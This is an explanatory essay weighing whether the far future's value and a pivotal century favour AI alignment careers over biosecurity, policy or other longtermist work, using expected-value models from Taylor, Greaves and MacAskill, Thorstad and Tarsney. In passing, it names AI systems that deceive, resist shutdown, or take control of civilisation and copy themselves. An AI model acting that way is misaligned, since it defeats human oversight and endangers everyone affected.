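# Do the value of the far future and a pivotal century justify choosing AI alignment over other longtermist work?

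## The question, and the exchange in which it was put

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017, building on earlier work by Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead and others. The usual argument for it is that future people matter as much as present people, there may be vastly more of them, and what people do today can affect how their lives go and whether they exist at all. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions.

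Much longtermist work aims to prevent an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential through extinction or another permanent bad outcome. Many longtermists think advanced AI is the most likely cause of one, so they tend to advise people choosing a career to go into AI alignment, research aimed at making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. But there are other ways to work on the long-run future, and it isn't obvious that the reasons for caring about that future are also reasons to choose alignment over the others. This question came up in 2022 in the comments on a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with one's time and money.

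### A table of opinions

The post was *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*, by Jordan Taylor, a doctoral student who writes algorithms for simulating quantum systems. Taylor was thinking of moving into AI safety (used in the post to mean roughly the same as alignment) and wanted to know how wrong someone could be about AI and the future before the move stopped making sense.

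To find out, Taylor estimated the expected value of the career. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, although it saves nobody 999 times out of a thousand. Taylor acknowledged that safety work probably gets most of its expected value from unlikely outcomes, and expected people looking back on it to find it less impressive than the estimate would lead them to expect.

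In outline, the calculation is a chain of multiplications and one division:

> expected value of one career = P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(it causes an existential catastrophe by default) × P(the alignment field averts that catastrophe) ÷ (number of people in the field) × V

Taylor uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can do most economically useful tasks better than a very effective person in the relevant field. V is the expected value of the far future, meaning the probability-weighted value of everything that happens after the next century or so if no existential catastrophe occurs first. The terms before V together give the change in the probability of catastrophe that one person brings about, written Δ.

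Taylor put the chance of AGI within twenty years at about 20%, and gave the alignment field a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work plausibly matters. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by default and that 1,000 people work in the field. Then Δ is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or two in a million. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so this is a fiftieth of a basis point. If V is a trillion lives, also an illustrative figure, the career saves two million lives in expectation. If a sceptic cut all three probabilities to a tenth of these values, the result would fall by a factor of a thousand, to 2,000 lives.

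Each column of the table stood for a different set of opinions, from very sceptical to very worried, and Taylor found that only "a pretty specific combination of confident beliefs" makes the work look unimportant. One has to think that the field will have plenty of staff, which makes the divisor in the formula large; that its research is very unlikely to help, which makes the chance of averting disaster tiny; and that humanity will very probably go extinct soon anyway, which makes V small. A person could also reach the same conclusion through ethics, by being all but certain that the mere existence of happy future people has no value. Taylor reckoned that a credence of about 0.01% or less in every moral theory that does value such lives would be enough to reject safety work on this ground, and asked whether anyone could really be that sure.

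Taylor deliberately leaned towards slow timelines, for two reasons. If the career still looked good under opinions far from Taylor's own, Taylor would not have to reconsider the decision with every piece of AI news. Taylor also wanted to persuade people who doubted that AGI was near, since those who expected it soon probably needed less convincing.

Other forum users found problems. One pointed out that dividing the field's effect by its headcount gives the average contribution, when a newcomer should care about the marginal one. Another questioned whether the effect was positive, since safety research might persuade decision-makers that the problem is under control, draw talented people into building more capable AI, or put dangerous ideas into print. Taylor had written that such harms were unlikely to outweigh the benefits, but revised the sentence to say that they might, while maintaining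 that they would have to be very bad to cancel out a real reduction in extinction risk. The concession matters because a huge V magnifies a harmful Δ as much as a helpful one.

### Numbers that belong to 2022

Taylor's estimates of when AGI would arrive, and of how many people were working on its safety, are now out of date. Taylor gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, 20% within twenty and 50% within fifty, but held these forecasts weakly and based them largely on priors. By February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus averaged 25% for AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. That November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately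 slowed development. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article comparing groups of forecasters, reports a later median date of 2050 from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events). The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a human costs. Recent experience gives some reason to doubt the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that nearly all groups had expected slower progress than occurred, with superforecasters among the least accurate.

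In the most optimistic column, Taylor assumed that about 100 people would work in the field over the following two decades. A commenter replied that more than 100 already did, and Taylor agreed that this was probably right. A 2025 count put the total at about 1,100, with about 600 of them in technical research.

These updates have opposite effects, and both are too small relative to V to overturn the finding. A 20% chance of AGI can rise at most fivefold, and going from 100 people to 1,100 divides each person's share by eleven.

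### The comment and the reply

One commenter objected on different grounds, writing that Taylor's larger numbers were due in large part to the very high expected value of the far future and, to a lesser extent, to "us living in the hinge of history". The phrase goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. The hinge-of-history hypothesis is that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Influence here means, roughly, how much good a given amount of effort can do at a given time.

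V is an explicit factor in the calculation, the last and by far the largest. The claim that this century is pivotal is implicit in two assumptions that would have been unreasonable in most centuries. The first is that an event that decides the fate of the whole future may well happen within a working lifetime. The second is that a field of a few hundred or a few thousand people has a fair chance of changing the outcome.

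The commenter did not say that either belief was false, but argued that they don't settle which longtermist project someone should choose. A very high ethical value in absolute terms, the commenter wrote, should not be "dispositive in causing someone to choose careers in AI alignment".

Taylor agreed that those other careers were surely also tremendously valuable, and had "no idea" whether they were more or less so than AI safety. The post had not tried to compare them, Taylor said, though a comparison would be useful. The alternative Taylor had in mind was "a regular career in academia or something", and AI safety had come up because it seemed a good personal fit and there were openings. The post makes a similar concession to an imagined critic who thinks a would-be safety researcher might do more good elsewhere: "Fair enough, that's a matter of evidence."

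The commenter's list of alternatives needs some explaining, since to an outsider the jobs can sound much alike.

- **AI alignment** researchers study how AI systems come to have the goals they have. They look inside trained models for signs of deception, for instance, or try to build systems that won't resist being shut down.
- **Technical biosecurity** is engineering and scientific work on defences against pandemics: detecting new pathogens early, designing better protective equipment, cleaning the air in buildings.
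- **Community building** brings other people into this kind of work and helps them become good at it. Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, describes one form of it, teaching the ideas of effective altruism through a career guide. Another is the MATS programme, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Its applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.
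- **Grantmaking** means deciding which people and projects get a foundation's money, which involves finding and judging them first.
- **Macrostrategy** is research into which large-scale priorities and plans would most improve the long-run future. Somebody doing it might ask whether the world should worry more about extinction or about bad values becoming permanent.

The commenter also listed AI policy, which tries to influence the development of AI through laws, standards and institutions.

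### Great good, and more good

This exchange involves two conclusions. The absolute conclusion is that a career in alignment does a great deal of good, and the comparative conclusion is that it does more good than some other career. Taylor explicitly argued for the absolute one, as the table was meant to answer whether more people should be working on AI safety.

The absolute conclusion, that alignment work has enormous expected value, is sometimes all a person needs. It pretty much settles the matter if the alternative is an ordinary academic job with a modest expected effect on the world. Taylor was in that position, or believed so. But it doesn't settle a choice between alignment and pandemic defences, because work on pandemic defences plausibly has enormous expected value too.

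Four years later, Hassan (2026), a first-year university student, redid the calculation with deliberately sceptical inputs in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* Hassan multiplied the risk reduction one researcher causes by the number of people at stake, then converted the lives saved into donations to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how cheaply they save lives. Hassan estimated that a new safety researcher does as much good as donating about $5 million a year to those charities.

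The figure deserves little trust. Hassan had credited a forecasting group with a 0.75% estimate of AI catastrophe when its published figure was 25%, an error that made the case for safety work look weaker than it should have. Hassan now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions entail. Even if every input had been right, the result would still have compared alignment with giving to global health. Michael Dickens, one of the commenters, remarked that the useful comparison for a longtermist was with other longtermist work. Hassan agreed that such a comparison would be "incredibly useful" and put the chance of doing it next at 20%.

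### The argument, premise by premise

Neither Taylor nor Hassan claimed that alignment beats every other longtermist career. A reader could easily come away thinking that they had shown it, though, and other people have argued for something close to it. simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022), in *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, told anyone who places most moral value in the future, and who wants an impactful career, to strongly consider working on AI or on things that will shape its development. Written out in full, the argument from the two premises to a career in alignment goes like this:

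1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the far future has an immense expected value, V.
2. People alive now have unusual power over whether humanity avoids it.
3. Misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe in the coming decades.
4. One more person working on alignment lowers the probability of that catastrophe by some amount, Δ, which is small but not negligible.
5. So a career in alignment has an enormous expected value, roughly Δ × V.
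6. People who want to do the most good should take whichever career open to them has the highest expected value.
7. Therefore they should choose alignment.

The first five lines make a reasonably coherent argument. If the premises are true, the absolute conclusion in line 5 follows, but many people dispute the premises. The fourth attracts some of the sharpest criticism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, commented under Hassan's post that the whole difficulty lies in making one's impact positive.

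The argument fails at the step to line 7. Under line 6, people should take the career with the highest expected value, but line 5 establishes only that alignment's expected value is high. The conclusion "choose alignment" also requires that no other career open to the person has a higher expected value, and nothing in the first five lines shows this. An engineer who works on pandemic defences could write the same lines with "an engineered pandemic" in place of "misaligned AI" and also get an enormous number.

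People who give this sort of advice often see the gap. simeon_c and Amber Dawn say the biggest crux of their post is how bad biological risks could be and how they compare with the risks from AI. That comparison is the missing premise, or a good part of it, and it is a claim about the world that needs its own argument.

The advice can also flip when that premise changes and the stakes do not. In June 2022, *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) urged more effective altruists to try technical AI safety research early in their careers. tlevin withdrew that conclusion in a May 2023 edit, which said most of them should go into AI governance instead, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. The main change was in tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort produces. Governance now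 looked more tractable and alignment research less so. tlevin did not report any change of mind about the size of the future or the importance of the present.

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* goes further in the same direction. It asks people who want to maximise their impact to reconsider direct safety work altogether, and suggests earning money to donate or taking a "meta" career, helping other people do good. The post argues that nobody knows how effective safety work is, not that the work is bad, so its doubt is about Δ.

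Nobody had used the calculator to compare AI alignment with other longtermist work, but Hassan described how to do it. Hassan wrote that running it for pandemics or nuclear war would mean replacing three inputs: the probability of the catastrophe, the amount by which extra staff reduce that probability, and the contribution of the particular person choosing a career. Even then, Hassan would act on the result only if one career came out ahead by a factor of roughly five or more.

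## How large the expected value of the far future is

Philosophers' published estimates of the far future's value are often at least a trillion times larger than the V of one trillion lives used to illustrate Taylor's formula. They reach these estimates by multiplying the number of people who could live by the probability that those people ever will. The number of possible people makes the estimates enormous, but most of the disagreement is about the probability.

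### Counting the people who could live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the stars could support. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. With very advanced technology, the energy of one star might power 10⁴² computer operations a second. Simulating a human mind takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the whole supercluster could support 10³⁸. If each of them lives for about a century, then every century in which nobody uses those stars means the loss of 10³⁸ potential lives. Bostrom also gave a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that a computer could hold a conscious mind. Ten billion biological humans around each star would make 10²³ people, and over ten trillion potential lives would still be lost with each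 second of delay.

Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of what they offer, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses six scenarios that the researcher Toby Newberry drew up. In each scenario, the number of future people is the number of centuries civilisation might last multiplied by the number of people who could live in each century.

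| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The top row gives humanity about a million years, which is roughly how long a mammal species lasts.

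Because these scenarios differ by so many orders of magnitude, the probability-weighted average of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest one that a person takes at all seriously. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure that humanity will stay on Earth and sees a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way. The Earth scenario contributes just under 10¹⁴ lives to the average, while the Milky Way scenario contributes 10³², about 10¹⁸ times as many.

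Pessimistic scenarios change the expected number of future people much less than optimistic ones do. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone expects ten billion people per century for a million years, then giving a 1% chance to a trillion people per century for a hundred million years multiplies the expected number by about a hundred.

Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They think it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will never settle space or create digital minds, since there is no known scientific obstacle to either. They recognise that many readers won't want to rest a moral theory on these possibilities, so they repeat their calculations with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, based only on the top row of the table.

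### What a hundred dollars buys

Greaves and MacAskill convert numbers of people into value by starting from total utilitarianism, the view that a world is as good as the sum of the welfare in it, and assuming that future lives will on average be well worth living. They then estimate how many lives $100 would save, or add to the future, if society spent it on reducing various risks. They compare these estimates with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

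| Spending | V = 10²⁴ | V = 10¹⁸ | V = 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI safety beats the nets in every column. Pandemic preparation falls just short of them in the last, and asteroid detection falls far short.

For the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, deliberately below the 1–10% that surveyed experts tend to give. They then assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would eliminate 1% of that risk. This would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 for $1 billion, or one in a trillion for $100.

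Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures. The asteroid figures are better founded, because astronomers can count asteroids. The pandemic figures come from an estimate for strengthening healthcare systems in general and assume a cost near the top of the expected range, so they probably understate what a project aimed at the worst pandemics could do. The gap between the AI and pandemic rows is therefore a poor guide to choosing a field.

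Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate, Adam, whose only two options are to train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They say that a donor's reasons to prefer AI safety over poverty reduction apply to Adam as well. Their case also depends on how little the world was spending on long-term projects in 2021, when the one major foundation focused on AI risk gave under $30 million a year to it. They aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best of these projects.

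### What constant risk does to the future

A civilisation has to survive for 10,000 centuries to reach even the smallest total in Newberry's table. Many people who cite these totals also believe that humanity is in great danger now, and David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this belief is hard to reconcile with the totals.

Thorstad begins with a simple model. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the probability of extinction in each century, the same for every century. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through the next as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future, including this century, is

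> v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20%, this comes to 4v. The future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity is unlikely to last much longer than that. With r at 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century, worth v, plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

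> (f × r) × (v/r) = fv

The risk r cancels because, when it is higher, cutting it by a given fraction is more likely to save humanity, but the expected future is proportionally smaller. A project that removes 1% of this century's risk is therefore worth 0.01v, whether that risk is 20% or 0.2%. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth v, the value of one extra century.

Later centuries could be better than this one. If the value of a century grew with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, a 1% cut in a 20% risk would gain about 6v, which is still only a handful of centuries. Making the project's effects permanent adds little. Cutting the risk by 1% in every century from now on gains only 0.05v when the risk starts at 20%, because humanity would still face nearly a 20% chance of extinction each century.

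### What happens if the risk falls

The result is very different if extinction risk is high for a while and then falls permanently to a very low level. Thorstad calls this possibility the "time of perils," a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

In the simplest case, the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, the centuries after it are worth v × 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999v. Adding this century makes 10,000v. A 1% relative cut in this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, so it gains 0.002 × 10,000v = 20v. The same cut gained 0.01v under constant risk, so it is 2,000 times as valuable here, entirely because the risk in later centuries is lower.

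The length of the dangerous period also matters. The table below applies Thorstad's formula to a 1% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk stays at 20% throughout the period.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2v | 0.16v | 0.04v | 0.01v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.28v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
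| 0.01% | 20v | 16v | 2.7v | 0.3v | 0.01v |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so how safe the world becomes afterwards makes little difference to the future's expected value.

Greaves and MacAskill's figures also depend on the level of risk after this century. If that risk is 0.01% per century, humanity survives for about 10,000 more centuries on average. At ten billion lives per century, that is 10¹⁴ lives, their restricted estimate, and $100 spent on AI safety saves the equivalent of 100 lives. If the risk instead stays at 20% per century forever, surviving this century is worth only 5v, or 50 billion lives, and the same $100 saves the equivalent of 0.05 lives. That is about twice what malaria nets achieve, which is far from astronomical. So someone who thinks today's risk is 20% must assume a time of perils to justify even the most cautious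 of the three estimates.

Someone could expect a vast future without thinking this century is unusual, if they believe extinction risk is already around 0.01% per century. But then cutting this century's risk by 1% lowers the probability of extinction by only one in a million, and the gain is 0.01v again. Work on today's risks has astronomical value only if the risk is substantial now and very low later. That would make this century unusual, which is close to what the hinge-of-history hypothesis claims, although that hypothesis covers influence of every kind. The size of the future and the importance of this century are therefore not independent reasons to work on AI alignment. Someone who still thinks the present is dangerous but comes to doubt that it is special should also lower their estimate of V.

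Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting the danger to pass and finds them all too weak.

- **Humanity might grow wiser.** Thorstad finds this vague, and where it is specific, too small. If the nations of the world acted as one, for example, they would care about all of humanity and not only their own citizens. But several countries already contain a twentieth of the world's people, so unity would raise the importance they attach to survival by a factor of twenty at most.
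- **Richer societies might buy more safety.** Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic model in which they do, and in which the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology.
- **Settling other planets would spread the risk.** This protects people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Toby Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand this century, against one in six for existential risk as a whole.

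Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI might end the danger, for example if a single system took control of civilisation and could manage the other risks. This is a large omission for people considering alignment, because an AI that reliably did what people intended might be the most likely way to get later risk low.

We can also reply to Thorstad's model without settling whether the danger will pass. Suppose a person gives only a 10% chance to the one-century time of perils and 90% to a constant risk of 20%. The expected gain from a 1% cut in risk is then 0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 0.01v, or about 2v. That is a tenth of the gain if the time of perils were certain, but still two hundred times the gain under constant risk. Thorstad's model is a good reason to lower V, but it lowers V to a few centuries only for someone who is nearly certain that the danger will never pass.

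### If creating happy people has no value

Nearly all the value in these estimates comes from people who will never exist if humanity goes extinct. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. On this view, extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of 10²⁴ later people would add nothing to the loss, so V drops out of the calculation.

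Greaves and MacAskill accept that person-affecting views weaken the case for preventing extinction. They reply that some AI catastrophes would still leave a large future population. A misaligned AI, or a dictator aided by an obedient AI, might take control of civilisation and fill the galaxy with beings whose lives go badly. Work that prevents this improves the lives of a population that will exist in some form either way, which is a benefit under most ethical theories. The reply doesn't cover the narrowest person-affecting views, under which two futures that contain different people can't be compared. It also doesn't apply to catastrophes that kill everyone.

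Other theories do value new people but don't add up their welfare. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) give an example in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* with ten billion people, each at welfare level 1. One could raise all of them to 2, or create any number of new people at 1.5. Total utilitarianism favours creating the new people if there are enough of them. Average utilitarianism never does, because adding them can't bring the average above 1.5. On this view, the huge size of a future population would no longer seem to be a strong reason to prioritise the far future.

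Tarsney and Thomas point out that the example leaves out past people, animals (if their welfare counts) and any aliens, all of whom the average has to include. Suppose there is also a background population of 10¹⁵ beings at welfare 0 whom nobody can affect. Raising the ten billion people from 1 to 2 adds ten billion units of welfare, while creating ten billion people at 1.5 adds fifteen billion. The total population is nearly the same size in both cases, so the second option produces the higher average. With a large enough background population, average utilitarianism ranks options almost the same way as a theory that adds up how far each life is above the background average.

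The real background population is probably large. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Even if each is weighted by its number of brain cells and its lifespan, together they count for as much as about 23 trillion people, thousands of times the number alive today.

Whether this favours survival depends on how well off the background population is. If it consists mostly of small wild animals with short lives, its average welfare is probably near zero or slightly negative, and a future full of happy people would raise that average. If it consists mostly of flourishing alien civilisations, human survival might lower the average. The result also doesn't support person-affecting views, which deny that adding a happy person improves the world.

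If people who are unsure which moral theory is right treat that uncertainty like any other and maximise expected value, even a small credence in total utilitarianism can outweigh everything else, because so much is at stake if it is true. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty this way.

### Whether effects last

Even if the future is vast, an action today must have very long-lasting effects to influence much of it, and most effects fade. Greaves and MacAskill agree that the effects of many decisions fade, but they argue that some outcomes are hard to leave once the world has entered them. Humanity is very unlikely to evolve again after going extinct, and an AI that controlled civilisation could copy itself indefinitely.

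Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* tests how persistent such an effect must be by comparing two uses of $1 million. Spent on public health programmes in poor countries, the money would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in good health. The other use is research to prevent an existential catastrophe in the next thousand years, and Tarsney counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

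Some later event might cancel those benefits. If a second catastrophe destroys civilisation in the year 10,000, having averted the first one makes no difference after that. Averting the first one also matters little if another intelligent species would have replaced humanity anyway. Tarsney assumes that such events occur at a constant rate and asks how low the rate must be for the research to have a higher expected value than the alternative.

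Tarsney makes most of the other assumptions unfavourable to the research. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on its own survival for a thousand years, its chances of surviving would rise by just one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it would reduce the risk by two in a hundred trillion.

If humanity then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the research does more good than the health programmes as long as cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays in the Solar System and stops growing, they must happen less often than about once every 83 million years, which is a demanding condition for a civilisation around a single star. Much of the difficulty comes from the pessimistic assumption about how far the research reduces risk. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion,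 and the future Solar System held a hundred times as much value as today's, the research would do more good as long as cancelling events happened less often than about once every 170 years.

Tarsney then accounts for uncertainty about which of these pictures is right. Suppose there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events come no more than once in a million years. These two possibilities alone make the research at least 47 times as good as the health programmes, even with the pessimistic figure for what $1 million can do. Fading is thus a serious reason to reduce V, but it doesn't give someone who maximises expected value a reason to reject longtermism.

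### Small chances of enormous outcomes

However, the replies to both objections, constant risk and fading effects, can depend on possibilities that the person making the calculation thinks very unlikely. In Tarsney's example, the 47-fold advantage comes from assumptions with a joint probability of one in a million, and the research has only a minuscule chance of making any difference. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism may rest on either optimistic but plausible beliefs about the future or a willingness to act on tiny probabilities.

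Many people think it is a mistake to maximize expected value when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call the policy of always accepting such gambles fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill consider it one of the places where their argument is most likely to fail.

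Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles that starts with a certain but modest benefit. Each step slightly lowers the chance of winning and makes the prize much larger, so anyone who accepts every step ends up choosing a minute chance of a colossal prize. To avoid that, a person must refuse at some step, and so must hold that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in the odds. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that refusing is worse than accepting the gambles.

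They also argue that the chances of averting a catastrophe are less extreme than critics suppose. A cyclist who rides 35 miles has about a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and wearing a helmet isn't fanatical. By their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Whether an individual's chance is too small to act on depends on how much that person can do. A donor who gives $10,000 might change the probability by one in ten billion, far below anything people ordinarily act on. The illustrative career in Taylor's formula changed it by two in a million, which is similar to the cyclist's risk.

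That comparison covers the chance of making a difference, but the value of the far future is uncertain too. Someone who won't assume space settlement or digital minds can still use the restricted estimate, and on Greaves and MacAskill's figures AI safety then does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria nets. If they also won't assume that later risk will be low, AI safety does only roughly twice as much good, and their choice between it and malaria nets depends on how far they trust the guess about what $1 billion can do.

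## How much of the case for an AI safety career survives without future generations

An AI catastrophe that caused human extinction would kill all eight billion people alive now. Someone who gives no weight to people born later can rerun Taylor's calculation with eight billion lives in place of V.

### Eight billion lives and one career

If a career in AI safety lowers the chance of everyone dying by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The same person could instead take a well-paid job and donate to charities that save lives cheaply. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four, with average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved for grants from 2022 to 2024. The table uses $4,500.

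| Cut in the chance of everyone dying | Expected lives saved | Donations that save as many | Per year, over forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $36 million | $900,000 |
| 1 in ten million | 800 | $3.6 million | $90,000 |
| 1 in a hundred million | 80 | $360,000 | $9,000 |

A software engineer who donates $50,000 a year for forty years saves about 440 people. If Δ is one in a million, the safety career saves eighteen times as many. If Δ is one in ten million, it saves nearly twice as many, but that difference is too small to settle the choice when nobody knows Δ to within a factor of ten. If Δ is one in a hundred million, the safety career saves fewer than a fifth as many, and the engineer should keep the job and donate.

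Counting only people alive today, the illustrative career in Taylor's formula, with a Δ of two in a million, saves 16,000 lives. The sceptic's version, with a Δ of two in a billion, saves 16 lives, compared with 2,000 when future generations are included. Donating $72,000 would do as much good as saving those 16 lives.

These figures slightly overstate the safety career's advantage. Malaria mostly kills small children, who may have sixty years ahead of them if they survive, whereas *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the average person's remaining life expectancy at about forty years. Measured in years of life, the career's advantage shrinks by about a third. It shrinks further if the catastrophe is many decades away, because many people alive today will have died of something else by then. Some person-affecting views avoid this second reduction. *The person-affecting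 value of existential risk reduction* gives the example of a bomb with a thousand-year timer, which still harms the people it eventually kills if they were going to exist anyway. The reduction is also smaller if AI able to cause a catastrophe arrives within a decade, since most of the people it would threaten are already alive.

### What a government would pay

Governments put a monetary value on their citizens' lives when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that these valuations justify spending far more to prevent catastrophes than governments do now, even if future generations don't matter.

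Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They rely mainly on Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85% per decade. Such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident over the same period.

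The AI part of this sum is less certain than it looks because Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which could include an AI permanently taking control without killing most people.

Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures for the United States that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, with up to $10 billion going to AI. They assume the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation.

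They value each of those lives at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range. Such figures come from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or the extra wages they demand for accepting slightly more risk. The benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the discounted benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still more than the cost.

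Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They don't derive either figure from evidence about the individual measures. The one-in-a-thousand estimate seems plausible, but the whole result depends on it.

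Shulman and Thornley want longtermism to have a limited role in government policy. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. It might raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and pay researchers not to develop risky technologies. Voters would not accept this. They also think such a policy would add little safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

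Shulman and Thornley make an exception for refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Because refuges would save few people alive today, they say longtermists should try to persuade citizens to want them. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Apart from such persuasion, they say, longtermists should commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay for.

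*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk was worthwhile even with no weight on future generations. The exceptions mostly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

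### Passing the test and beating malaria nets

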